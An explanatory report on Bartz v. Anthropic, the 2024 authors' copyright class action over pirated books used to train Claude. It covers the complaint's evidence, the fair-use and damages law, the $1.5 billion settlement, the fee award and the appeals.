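# Bartz v. Anthropic: the authors' 2024 copyright complaint over pirated books

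## The lawsuit, the three authors, their lawyers and the law they relied on

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a US copyright lawsuit over pirated books and the training of AI models. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed it on 19 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as case No. 3:24-cv-05417. The defendant, Anthropic, is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of large language models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024), by the law firms Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, accuses Anthropic of downloading known pirated copies of books, copying them further and training Claude on them.

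The two sides settled before trial, signing terms in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the deal final approval on 20 July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). Martínez-Olguín took over the case from Judge William Alsup, who made the main rulings before taking inactive status at the end of 2025.

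### Copyright, registration and damages

The writers pleaded one claim, copyright infringement. The Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 106) gives the owner of a book's copyright several exclusive rights, and this case depended on the reproduction right, which covers making copies. A person can infringe it without selling or publishing anything. Saving a pirated e-book to a server makes a copy, and so does duplicating a dataset that contains the book. The writers could therefore sue over copies made to train Claude, whether or not Claude ever reproduced their text.

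Many authors sign that right over to a publisher or hold it through a company of their own. An author who has given up legal title but still earns royalties counts as a "beneficial" owner and may also sue. One pirated book can therefore have two rightful claimants, which is why publishers and their lawyers later became involved in a case that three authors had started.

Authors hold copyright from the moment they write a work down, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. An owner who registered only after the infringement began usually cannot collect statutory damages or attorneys' fees, unless the registration came within three months of first publication. If the owner registered within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true.

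These rules largely determined who shared in the settlement. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Martínez-Olguín rejected several objections to those limits. Like Alsup before her, she reasoned that they ensured that every book in the class could use its registration as evidence and qualify for statutory damages. Some authors lost out through no fault of their own. In *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals and scams, one author complained that a publisher had failed to register three books, which cost the author the payout on all three. That publisher stood to take half the money for the two books it did register.

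Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c), a copyright owner can choose statutory damages instead of actual losses and the infringer's profits, and so doesn't have to prove what the infringement cost. The court or jury sets an amount between $750 and $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, as the three authors alleged, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. The owner gets one award per work, however many copies the infringer made.

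For a writer with one pirated book, the claim was worth at least $750, which Alsup called the most common award in copyright cases, but a federal lawsuit costs far more than that. The writers sued for a group because the combined claims could be worth much more. The settlement eventually covered 482,460 books, which come to about $362 million at $750 each and about $72 billion at $150,000 each. Nobody could count on the higher figure. Martínez-Olguín cited an earlier judge's warning that a multi-billion-dollar verdict of this kind might exceed constitutional limits.

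### Fair use and the proposed class

Anthropic's main defence was fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. A court weighs four factors under 17 U.S.C. § 107:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it gives the copied work a new purpose or character
- the nature of the copied work, since creative writing gets stronger protection than bare fact
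- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

No single factor is decisive, and the defendant has the burden of proof. A court can also reach different answers for different copies of the same book. For example, a company might have a good defence for a copy it used in training but a poor one for a copy it only kept.

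The writers filed a putative class action, a suit in which a few named plaintiffs seek to represent a larger group that a judge has not yet certified as a class. To certify it, the judge must find, among other things, that the group is too large for everyone to join by name, that its members share important legal or factual questions, and that the named plaintiffs are typical of the rest and will represent them fairly. The judge also appoints class counsel, the lawyers who act for the whole class. After certification, the result binds every member who does not opt out.

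In their complaint, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser proposed a class of people, estates and literary trusts that owned registered copyrights in books used in Anthropic's training, research or development. The definition excluded publishers and, read literally, also excluded companies that authors, including Bartz, had set up to hold their own rights.

### The three authors

Andrea Bartz is a New York journalist and novelist whose thrillers include *The Lost Night* and *We Were Never Here*. She registered the copyright in *The Lost Night* under the name of her company, Andrea Bartz, Inc. Charles Graeber, also a New York journalist, wrote *The Good Nurse*, a true-crime book about a nurse who murdered patients, and *The Breakthrough*, on cancer immunotherapy. Kirk Wallace Johnson, of Los Angeles, wrote *The Fishermen and the Dragon* and *The Feather Thief*, which is about the theft of rare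 birds from a natural history museum. He also founded the List Project, a nonprofit that has helped resettle more than 2,500 Iraqis who worked for American organisations during the Iraq war.

All three made sworn declarations in September 2025, which Lieff Cabraser (2025) excerpted in a press release. Only Graeber described how he came to sue. He said that when he heard about Anthropic's piracy, he saw a threat to the copyright protections that he and many thousands of others depend on, and he called at once to offer to join the case. Bartz spoke of the labour that authors and publishers had put into the books, and told AI companies that "our intellectual property isn't yours for the taking." Johnson said the settlement affirmed "that it's wrong to steal", and that nobody has to give up everything they valued for the sake of big technology companies.

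The writers made these statements more than a year after the filing, to persuade a judge to approve a settlement. The statements focus on piracy, perhaps partly because Alsup had already ruled on fair use and piracy was what remained of the case. In 2024 the writers had a broader grievance. They complained that Claude let anyone produce, for little or no money, the kind of text that people pay writers for, and Susman Godfrey announced the suit as a demand for "consent and compensation".

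According to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026), an amended complaint of 4 December 2024 added the authors' loan-out companies, which the authors own and which hold or market their rights. The final class representatives were Graeber as an individual and two companies, Andrea Bartz, Inc. and Johnson's MJ + KJ, Inc. The three authors answered document requests, gave depositions, travelled to San Francisco for hearings and helped to negotiate the settlement. They asked for $50,000 each for this work, but Martínez-Olguín called that unreasonable and allowed $15,000 each.

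### Three firms file, and two become class counsel

Susman Godfrey, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein, and Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard brought the suit together. Susman Godfrey's team was the partners Justin Nelson (co-lead counsel), Rohit Nath, Alejandra Salinas and Jordan Connors and the associate J. Craig Smyser. Lieff Cabraser's lawyers on the complaint were Rachel Geman, Reilly Stoler, Wesley Dozier and Anna Freymann. Cowan DeBaets (2024) published nearly the same announcement as Susman Godfrey, with its own lawyer Scott Sholder as the contact.

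Neither announcement explains how the firms divided the work, but later filings give some detail. Alsup found Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser experienced in class actions, including copyright ones, and noted that they represented related parties in suits against other AI companies. By 1 December 2025, Lieff Cabraser had logged about 13,150 hours on the case and Susman Godfrey about 9,340. Cowan DeBaets's role is less clear. The firm says it was co-counsel to the named plaintiffs from the beginning, but it did not formally appear in the case until September 2025, the day before the first hearing on the settlement.

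Alsup, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set out that history in *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025), days before he left the bench. When the plaintiffs asked him to certify a class, they still wanted only authors in it. Alsup expected problems with books whose authors had assigned all their rights to a publisher, so he asked both sides about a class of everyone who owned the reproduction right. The plaintiffs' lawyers took up the idea, and he certified a single class of authors and publishers. In a footnote and a signature block of their motion, the lawyers had listed Cowan DeBaets as "Additional Counsel for the Class", but Alsup appointed only Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser.

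With publishers now in the class, the two appointed firms brought in two more, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel". Cowan DeBaets returned as "Authors' Coordination Counsel". A draft notice to the class listed all five firms, and a sixth, as "The Lawyers Representing You". At the hearing on 8 September 2025, Alsup said that "there will be not one penny paid to any lawyer except class counsel". Nelson replied that publishers had to be "in the tent" and that the extra firms had benefited the whole class. Alsup said he could not rule out changing his mind, but that the extra lawyers were working at their own risk and would "probably never" get paid from the fund.

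### The fee award

In December 2025 class counsel asked for $300 million, 20 per cent of the fund. Alsup complained that it took some digging in the supporting papers to see where the money would go. The two appointed firms would get $225 million, and Edelson, Oppenheim + Zebrak and Cowan DeBaets would get $75 million between them. Courts usually measure such requests against the lodestar, the hours worked multiplied by the lawyers' hourly rates, which a judge may then raise or lower with a multiplier. Alsup calculated that class counsel wanted about 8 times their lodestar and that the three other firms wanted about 11, 14 and 96 times theirs.

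Alsup opposed paying the three firms anything, even out of class counsel's own share. He wrote that class counsel could and should have done most of the work themselves, and that publishers who want their own lawyers normally pay for them. If the fund paid instead, those publishers would get a better deal than everyone else in the class. The notice to class members had also left out the extra $75 million. Most seriously, he saw "a genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the firms rich fees for using their influence to keep publishers and authors in the class, since Anthropic could abandon the settlement if too many members opted out.

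Alsup suspected this but had not investigated it, and he suggested that his successor might appoint someone who would. In the firms' favour, more than 170 publishers supplied contact details for class members, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the eligible books, a very high rate for a class action. It is unclear how much credit the coordinating firms deserve for this, since publicity was heavy and the appointed firms and the settlement administrator also contributed.

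In March 2026, class counsel cut their fee request to $187.5 million, 12.5 per cent of the fund. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that the lawyers no longer contested the court's resistance to paying firms it had not appointed.

Martínez-Olguín cut it again. Judges in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, often start from 25 per cent of a settlement fund, but she held that a percentage of so large a fund would hand the lawyers a windfall. She went by hours instead:

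- Class counsel reported about 22,490 hours already worked and projected another 11,891 up to February 2027.
- At rates of $550 to $2,250 an hour, that gave a lodestar of $27,082,963.
- The $187.5 million request was 6.92 times that figure, well above what courts in the region had allowed in comparable cases. She settled on 3.75 times.

The fee came to $101,561,111, nearly 6.8 per cent of the fund, or roughly $2,950 for each hour, including hours not yet worked. She held back a tenth of it until the lawyers account for the distribution. The other firms got nothing, and she refused to reimburse $340,000 that lawyers the court had not appointed had paid towards the costs of the litigation. She added no reasoning of her own on the exclusion and referred to Alsup's memorandum, so an appeals court would largely have to review his view.

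### The appeals

Three firms have filed two appeals with the Ninth Circuit. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak filed together, just before the deadline of 19 August 2026. They are presumably the "two law firms" in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Cowan DeBaets filed separately and told the court that it wants to change the order only as it applies to the firm, not the total fee. The romance novelist Courtney Milan, whose commentary Writer Beware relays, took this to mean that the firm will ask for a share of class counsel's $101.5 million.

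For a few weeks, it was uncertain whether the appeals would delay payments to authors. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out that Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak said they would focus on fees but had worded their notice as an appeal against the whole judgment. Under the settlement agreement, an appeal "solely with respect to the Fee Award" does not delay when the settlement takes effect, as the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted in *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026).

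Class counsel took the same view in Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Status Report* (2026) of 2 September, when both appeals were pending, and wrote that Anthropic agreed. They added that Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million would more than cover any money that has to be set aside for the firms' claims. They also said that a filing by an objector, Stacy Werner, was late and was not a proper notice of appeal. In November the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website told authors and publishers to expect the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026.

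## The authors' case: what the complaint alleged and on what evidence

When the three authors sued in August 2024, they had seen none of Anthropic's internal records, and Anthropic had not published a full list of Claude's training data. Their lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, admitted in the complaint that the authors could not work out what the training data contained "with perfect accuracy" (¶ 55). They relied instead on research papers, press reports and social media posts. Plaintiffs often start this way, because a complaint only has to allege facts that make the claim plausible, and the proof can wait until the defendant has handed over documents.

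The lawyers' argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic used a public dataset called The Pile to train Claude (¶¶ 31, 41–42).
2. The Pile contained Books3, a collection of pirated books (¶¶ 32–39).
3. Books3 contained four of the plaintiffs' books (¶¶ 56–58).
4. Anthropic therefore copied those books, and knew that they were pirated (¶¶ 40, 43).

The plaintiffs' lawyers also alleged a motive (¶¶ 28–30). Claude could take in a book of up to 75,000 words and write coherently about it. The lawyers argued that it could have learned this only from long, well-written texts, which made books especially valuable as training material. This motive doesn't explain why Anthropic would want pirated books in particular.

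### The Pile, Books3 and Bibliotik

The nonprofit EleutherAI released The Pile on 1 January 2021. The dataset contains 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including patents, court opinions and YouTube subtitles (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). Books3, its second-largest component, contains 196,640 books and takes up about 101 GiB. EleutherAI wanted books because their length helps a model learn to follow context over many pages and tell coherent stories.

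Shawn Presser, an independent developer, made Books3 in 2020. According to the tweets quoted in ¶ 35, he wanted an equivalent of two book datasets that OpenAI had used, and he suspected that one of them might be all of LibGen. LibGen (Library Genesis) is a shadow library, an online collection that distributes copyrighted books without permission. Presser told WIRED, in *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever* (2023), that he was looking for a way to download LibGen when he found a group called The Eye, which hosted links to books from another shadow library, Bibliotik. He converted the files with a script by the late open-access activist Aaron Swartz and finished in a week.

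This step of the argument is solid, because the dataset's creators documented where the books came from. The lawyers also tried to show that EleutherAI knew it had a legal problem (¶ 38), but they quoted selectively. They cited a remark by Gao and colleagues that researchers rarely acknowledge that processing and distributing other people's data may break copyright law, but left out the argument that follows, that EleutherAI's own use was lawful because it was non-commercial and transformative. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) says that Books3 is "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works" and then claims fair use. The lawyers quoted the first statement and left out the second.

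The omission doesn't help Anthropic much, since a company that sells access to Claude can't call its use non-commercial. The lawyers also left out a more useful admission by Gao and colleagues, who wrote that the owners of the books had not authorised the host to post them online. Anthropic's researchers cited that paper in 2021, which is reasonable evidence that, if Anthropic used Books3, it knew what Books3 was.

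To show that their books were in the dataset, the authors relied on "public reporting", mainly by the journalist Alex Reisner. His *Revealed* (2023) covered the dataset for The Atlantic, which then published a searchable list of authors and titles. Reisner had to extract the titles from long strings of text, and he warned in Lit Hub's *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy* that the work of an author missing from the list may still have been copied. The list is therefore much better evidence that a book was included than that it was left out. The complaint names Bartz's *The Lost Night*, Graeber's *The Good Nurse* and *The Breakthrough*, and Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*.

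### The "internet books" of 2021

The first step, from The Pile to Anthropic, is the weaker one. Part of the evidence for it is an early Anthropic research paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which describes a series of models trained on 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. According to an appendix, 55 per cent of the data was filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and 32 per cent, or 128 billion tokens, was "internet books". The rest came from smaller sources such as Wikipedia, patents and film scripts, "most of which we sourced from The Pile".

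In ¶ 41 the lawyers reversed the order of the paper's phrases. They put the words about The Pile first, as a description of the whole dataset, and only then mentioned that internet books made up 32 per cent of it. A reader would conclude that most of the dataset, and probably the books, came from The Pile. In the original, the phrase about The Pile most naturally refers to the smaller sources. The paper's main text supports this reading, because Askell and colleagues cite The Pile there only after mentioning "a number of smaller distributions".

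The Pile was also too small for the lawyers' reading to be right. Gao and colleagues measured about 0.29 tokens per byte across their dataset. At that rate, Books3 comes to roughly 32 billion tokens, a quarter of Anthropic's 128 billion tokens of books, and Anthropic did not train on any text twice. The Pile's Common Crawl portion comes to about 72 billion tokens, against Anthropic's 220 billion. Even if Anthropic had used all of The Pile's books and Common Crawl text, and had taken all its smaller sources from The Pile, that would have made up only about 40 per cent of its dataset. These figures are rough because the two groups split text into tokens differently, but the gap is large.

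The lawyers also called "internet books" a "code word in the industry" for pirated copies. The only source they cited for this was the paper itself, which doesn't define the phrase. The term could also cover out-of-copyright classics or self-published e-books. The Pile has a collection of each, but the two total only about 5 billion tokens.

The authors could fairly have used those numbers to ask where Anthropic got most of its books, but they didn't. At the average length of a book in Books3, 128 billion tokens is nearly 800,000 books. Anthropic was less than a year old, and The Pile could have supplied less than a third of that text, so most of the books came from somewhere else. Discovery later showed that Anthropic had downloaded far more books from LibGen and a second shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), than Books3 contained.

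The datasheet that the lawyers cited also contains some evidence against them. Biderman and colleagues listed papers describing models trained on each part of The Pile. They included Anthropic's 2021 paper under several parts, including court opinions, patents and film subtitles, but not under Books3. The list is not reliable enough to settle the matter, because it also omits the paper under Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, both of which the paper names as sources.

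The paper describes research models, not Claude, which Anthropic released only in March 2023. That distinction is less important because the authors' claim was about copying, and their proposed class covered books used in "research, or development" as well as in training Claude.

### The July 2024 confirmation

The authors had a more direct source for Claude itself. In July 2024, five weeks before they sued, Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* reported that Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez had confirmed the use of The Pile in Claude. The complaint quotes this in ¶ 42 and adds that Anthropic had also acknowledged this to Vox.

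In the remarks that Proof News quoted, Martinez was answering questions about YouTube and did not mention Books3. She said that The Pile includes "a very small subset of YouTube subtitles" and referred questions about YouTube's terms of service to the dataset's creators. EleutherAI had published code that let users build The Pile without particular components, so a company could use the dataset without the books.

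Still, the plaintiffs could fairly infer that Anthropic had copied Books3. EleutherAI had shuffled the documents from all 22 of the Pile's sources together, so if Anthropic downloaded the standard version, it copied the books, even if it filtered them out before training. The Eye took Books3 down only in August 2023, after copyright complaints (¶ 39), and Anthropic had released Claude and Claude 2 by then.

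### Testing Claude's memory of books

The complaint also says in ¶ 42 that independent researchers had tested Claude and "confirmed a high likelihood" that Anthropic had trained it on copyrighted books. The reference is to Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, who designed a multiple-choice test for models whose training data is secret. The test works as follows:

- The researchers take a passage from a book and have an AI model write three paraphrases of it.
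- They ask the model under test which of the four versions is the original. They repeat the question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain positions.
- They compare the model's score on an older, "suspect" book with its scores on books published in 2023 or later, which it can't have seen in training.

The researchers ran this test on 165 books, with about 34 passages from each. In the conference version of the paper, Claude 2.1 picked the original 73 per cent of the time for the suspect books, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Human volunteers managed about 34 per cent overall, and did slightly better on the new books than on the old ones. On a measure of how well Claude's scores separated the old books from the new, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude 2.1 scored 0.948. An earlier Claude model had written the paraphrases, which might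 have made the originals easier for Claude to spot, so the researchers repeated the test with paraphrases by ChatGPT. The score fell but was still high, at 0.884.

This is good evidence that Claude's training data included much of the text, but the text may not have come from copies of the books. Duarte and colleagues note that their suspect books were bestsellers, some of them out of copyright, and that such books are widely quoted and discussed online, so the passages may have come from blog posts and reviews. The researchers also had no list of the books Claude was trained on to check their results against. A later paper, *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), credits the method with improving detection but criticises errors in its dataset and calls the data behind its evaluation questionable.

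A bigger problem for the authors is that the test can't distinguish a pirated copy from a bought one, because the words are the same. The test supported the claim that Anthropic had trained on copyrighted books, but it could not link Anthropic to Books3. The authors said they had tested Claude themselves (¶ 55), but the complaint doesn't describe those tests or give their results.

### What the complaint said about other shadow libraries

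The complaint specifically accuses Anthropic of downloading only one collection of pirated books, Books3. It mentions Bibliotik mostly as the source of Books3, but ¶ 55 also lists it among repositories that "it is suspected Anthropic used". LibGen comes up first in Presser's guess about OpenAI (¶ 35), and then as a site where people could find pirated copies of the three authors' books (¶¶ 56–58). The complaint does not allege that Anthropic downloaded anything from LibGen, and it never mentions PiLiMi.

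The lawyers accused Anthropic of copying books "including but not limited to" those in Books3 (¶ 43), which left room for other sources. The complaint's opening paragraph also refers to "hundreds of thousands" of stolen books, but Books3 alone had nearly 200,000, so that phrase doesn't necessarily point to a second source. The authors seem to have suspected more piracy without being able to say where.

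### One claim and a broad class

The complaint contains a single claim, direct copyright infringement under 17 U.S.C. § 501 (¶¶ 68–74). The alleged infringement is the copying of books into training datasets. The lawyers alleged "on information and belief", the usual wording for something plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove, that the infringement was wilful and continuing. The highest statutory damages were available only if the infringement was wilful.

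The class definition in ¶ 59 covered copyright owners whose registered books Anthropic had used in training, research or development. It did not mention piracy or Books3, so a novelist would have been in the class even if Anthropic had bought the novel before training Claude on it. The definition also set no deadline for registration, although late registration usually rules out statutory damages.

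The authors asked for a jury trial and for:

- statutory damages, or compensation for actual losses if they preferred
- restitution and Anthropic's profits from the infringement
- a permanent order against further infringement
- interest, costs and lawyers' fees.

The plaintiffs did not specify an amount of damages. They also did not ask the court to order the destruction of the pirated files or of models trained on them, although the Copyright Act allows courts to order infringing copies destroyed.

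The complaint's most important omission was any claim that Claude had ever reproduced a passage from the authors' books. The authors wrote that Anthropic built Claude to "mimic the syntax, style, and themes" of its training material (¶ 6), but copyright does not protect style or themes as such. The music publishers who had already sued Anthropic did allege that Claude repeated their song lyrics, as O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic accused of seeking to profit from ‘strip-mining the human expression’*.

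The authors may have had no good examples of Claude reproducing their books. When Duarte and colleagues gave Claude 2.1 the start of a passage from a book suspected to be in its training data, it produced a close match for the continuation at most 8 per cent of the time, and those books were mainly bestsellers. By leaving Claude's output out of the complaint, the authors avoided having to prove what it could reproduce from each book in a very large class. But they also gave up what might have been their clearest evidence of harm to sales, a chatbot that gives users the text of a book for free.

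The authors brought no claim that Anthropic had helped others infringe or had stripped copyright notices from their books. They mentioned their exclusive right to distribute copies (¶ 70) but described no act of distribution. They also did not sue Presser or EleutherAI. According to Proof News, the plaintiffs in another case against EleutherAI had dropped it.

### The argument against fair use

Fair use is a defence, so the authors didn't have to address it in their complaint, but they called Anthropic's copying "manifestly unfair use" (¶ 44). Their argument on this point is mostly about the commercial nature of the copying and its effect on the market for books.

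The authors first objected that Anthropic hadn't bought the books. Anthropic had compared training to the way people learn the patterns of language. The authors replied that people who learn from books buy them, or borrow them from libraries that bought them, so writers get at least some payment. This is a strong argument against piracy, but it doesn't show that training on a purchased book would infringe. The authors thought it would. They called buying a copy a "basic and insufficient step" (¶ 6), and said that Anthropic also needed a licence to copy the book for training. They treated the download and the training as parts of one wrong, and didn't say what should happen if a court approved of only one.

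The lawyers also argued that Anthropic could have paid for a licence (¶ 46). They wrote that OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training data, and that the Copyright Clearance Center had recently launched a collective licence. But the sellers they named, Axel Springer, News Corporation and the Associated Press, are mainly news companies. They also dated this market to "the last two years", so it would barely have existed when Anthropic assembled its 2021 dataset. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Anthropic owed a licence fee only if it needed permission, which the fair use defence disputes.

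The authors' broadest argument was that cheap machine-written text would dilute the market for books by people (¶¶ 48–52). Their main example was Tim Boucher, who reportedly used Claude and ChatGPT to produce 97 books in less than a year. Each took him six to eight hours, and he sold them for $1.99 to $5.99. They also described AI-generated imitations that flooded Amazon when the journalist Kara Swisher published her memoir, and "garbage books" sold under the name of the writer Jane Friedman. The Authors Guild had found that full-time authors earned a median of just over $20,000 a year from writing. For traditionally published authors, about half of that came from books. The lawyers said AI was already taking away the copywriting and journalism that made up the rest.

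The examples show that AI makes books quick to produce, but they give little evidence of lost sales. The headline of an article that the lawyers cited put Boucher's earnings at roughly $2,000, or about $20 per book. The lawyers did not link the Swisher and Friedman imitations to Claude. They promised to discuss the threat to the three plaintiffs "specifically below" (¶ 48), but mentioned no lost sale, contract or commission in the paragraphs on Bartz, Graeber and Johnson. Dilution is hard to prove for any single author because the harm would come from the volume of new text and would not require readers to swap one particular book for another.

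The lawyers cited $7.6 billion in investment in Anthropic, a valuation above $18 billion and more than $850 million in projected revenue for 2024 (¶ 5). The last figure is slightly off, because the Reuters headline in their footnote refers to annualised revenue by the end of 2024, which for a growing company is more than it earns during the year.

### Anthropic's public-benefit status

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. The authors' lawyers quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing "a company that's focused on public benefit", and argued that downloading hundreds of thousands of books from an illegal source fits neither that aim nor "core human values" (¶ 7). They also wrote that Anthropic had "cloaked itself in the rhetoric of 'AI safety'" and that its actions "made a mockery of its lofty goals" (¶ 20).

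This contrast had little legal weight, since a company's mission doesn't affect whether it infringed copyright. But it made the suit easy to report. O'Brien quoted the "mockery" line and noted that Anthropic had marketed itself as the more responsible AI developer. The accusation that Anthropic had gone to "great lengths" to conceal its training data (¶ 40) mattered more, because concealment can be evidence that an infringer knew it was doing wrong. However, the complaint's only example is Anthropic's general silence about its sources.

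## Anthropic's defence and the early motions before Judge Alsup

The court assigned the case to Judge William Alsup on 20 August 2024, the day after the authors filed it. He already knew fair use law well. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) points out that he had presided over *Oracle v. Google*, a long dispute about software code that Google copied for its Android phones. The Supreme Court ended the dispute in 2021 by ruling that the copying was fair use, and Anthropic later relied heavily on that ruling.

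Alsup issued a standing order on class actions on 23 August, according to the docket in Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024). It covered the factors he would weigh in any proposed settlement and the rules for interviewing potential class members. Alsup thereby gave both sides notice that he would look closely at any settlement made on behalf of absent authors.

### The October conference

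Anthropic waived formal service of the complaint, which gave it until 21 October to respond. When the parties filed a joint statement on 8 October (Dkt. 37), Anthropic planned to move to dismiss the case.

The first conference, on Thursday 10 October, lasted 33 minutes. The plaintiffs had alleged "based on public reporting" that their works were in Books3, and Alsup ordered their lawyers to share the basis for this with Anthropic's lawyers by the end of the week. A second order let the plaintiffs' lawyers ask Anthropic directly whether the books were in its training set. They could send a request to admit or deny it, or question a company representative under oath "as soon as tomorrow".

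These orders addressed the weakest part of the complaint, the inference that Anthropic had trained Claude on the authors' books. If that inference was wrong, the plaintiffs had no claim on the theory they had pleaded and therefore couldn't represent a class. Only Anthropic knew whether it was right. Plaintiffs often wait months for this kind of information, but Alsup let these plaintiffs seek it before Anthropic had answered the complaint. Confirmation would have meant they no longer needed to rely on public reporting, though a denial could have ended their case early.

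However, the question covered only the training set, and Anthropic could have downloaded a book without ever training on it. The difference between downloading and training became central to the case in 2025.

Alsup also set the schedule:

- 4 December 2024: last day to amend the complaint
- 6 March 2025: deadline for the motion for class certification
- 29 August 2025: end of fact discovery
- 1 October 2025: last day for other motions
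- 1 December 2025: jury trial.

This was a quick timetable for a large class action. Anthropic later suggested that Alsup was rushing the case so that he could retire. He replied in his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that he had set the trial date at this first conference and had never changed it. Under this schedule, Anthropic also risked facing a very large certified class in the spring, months before Alsup ruled on fair use.

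### Anthropic's answers and the abandoned motion to dismiss

Anthropic answered the complaint on 21 October and the amended complaint on 18 December, according to The Fashion Law's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Its main defence was fair use, as Moreno (2024) reported the day after the first answer in *Anthropic Says Fair Use Bars Authors' Copyright Class Action*. Anthropic also pleaded innocent infringement in the authors' case, according to *Anthropic raises 20 affirmative defenses, including fair use, innocent infringement, copyright misuse* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World about Anthropic's later answer to music publishers who had sued it over song lyrics. Six of the 20 defences in that answer were new, so Anthropic had presumably raised at least 14 against the authors. Defendants usually list every defence that might apply, because they can lose the ones they leave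 out.

A finding of innocent infringement could have cut the minimum damages for the books in the eventual settlement from about $362 million to about $96 million, though Anthropic would still have been liable. The defence would have been difficult for a company that had taken books from well-known pirate sites.

A motion to dismiss argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every allegation were true. A defendant normally has to file one before answering the complaint, so Anthropic had dropped the plan by 21 October, less than two weeks after the joint statement. The amended complaint gave Anthropic another chance in December, but it answered again instead. Alsup recorded the change of plan in his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) but did not explain it.

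Anthropic probably chose not to move to dismiss because the complaint gave it little to attack. In the music publishers' suit, it had moved to dismiss the claims that it was liable for its users' infringement and that it had removed copyright information from lyrics, but not the claim that it had copied the lyrics itself. The three authors claimed only that Anthropic itself had copied their work. Its main defence was fair use, which usually depends on facts that a complaint doesn't contain.

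Anthropic could still have argued that the link to Books3 was too speculative. But Alsup had just given the authors a quick way to test that link, so they might have returned with better evidence. Even a successful motion can achieve little. In the music publishers' case, the judge granted Anthropic's motion but let the publishers amend, and they filed a new complaint in April 2025.

### The amended complaint of 4 December

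The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, 2024), filed on the last day that Alsup's schedule allowed, added two loan-out companies as plaintiffs: Andrea Bartz, Inc., and MJ + KJ, Inc., which Johnson owns with his wife, Marie-Josée Cantin Johnson. It widened the class definition to include such companies (¶ 63) but still left out publishers.

The amendment fixed an ownership problem. Bartz's four novels were registered to her company, and two of Johnson's three books were registered to his. Without the companies as plaintiffs, Anthropic could have argued that the wrong people were suing over six of the nine works. Bartz and Johnson might have replied that they were beneficial owners, but adding the companies was simpler. Alsup noted that the authors amended "with consent", presumably Anthropic's.

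Exhibit A lists four works by Bartz, three by Johnson and two by Graeber, with their registration numbers. The list was probably not new, since the original complaint also had an Exhibit A and Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported at the time that the companies were apparently the only change. The authors still linked only four of the nine books to Books3. For the other five, they alleged only that pirated copies were available on sites such as LibGen.

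The authors also still relied on "public reporting" (¶¶ 58–60), although Alsup had let them put the question to Anthropic eight weeks earlier. They did not accuse Anthropic of downloading LibGen or PiLiMi, and the deadline for amendments then passed. That omission could have hurt them badly. When the music publishers later tried to add a claim about shadow libraries to their own suit, their judge refused because they had waited too long. Anthropic (2025), opposing a change to the schedule in that case, pointed out that the publishers had kept their suit separate from the authors' in August 2024 by arguing that it involved "different sources of data". The authors were better protected because they had never limited their claim to Books3, and the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads fitted it.

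### The request for an early ruling on fair use

Anthropic next asked Alsup to let it seek summary judgment on fair use before he decided on class certification (Dkt. 88). Summary judgment lets a judge decide an issue without a trial if the important facts are undisputed. Anthropic probably made the request because of the potential damages. The three authors could recover at most $1.35 million for their nine books, while a certified class could claim billions. An early win might have ended the case before a class was certified.

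The request also carried a risk, because a ruling before certification binds only the named plaintiffs. Other authors could still sue if Anthropic won, and could join a class afterwards and benefit from the ruling if it lost. Judges often certify a class first to spare defendants this disadvantage, but a defendant who asks for an early ruling gives up that protection.

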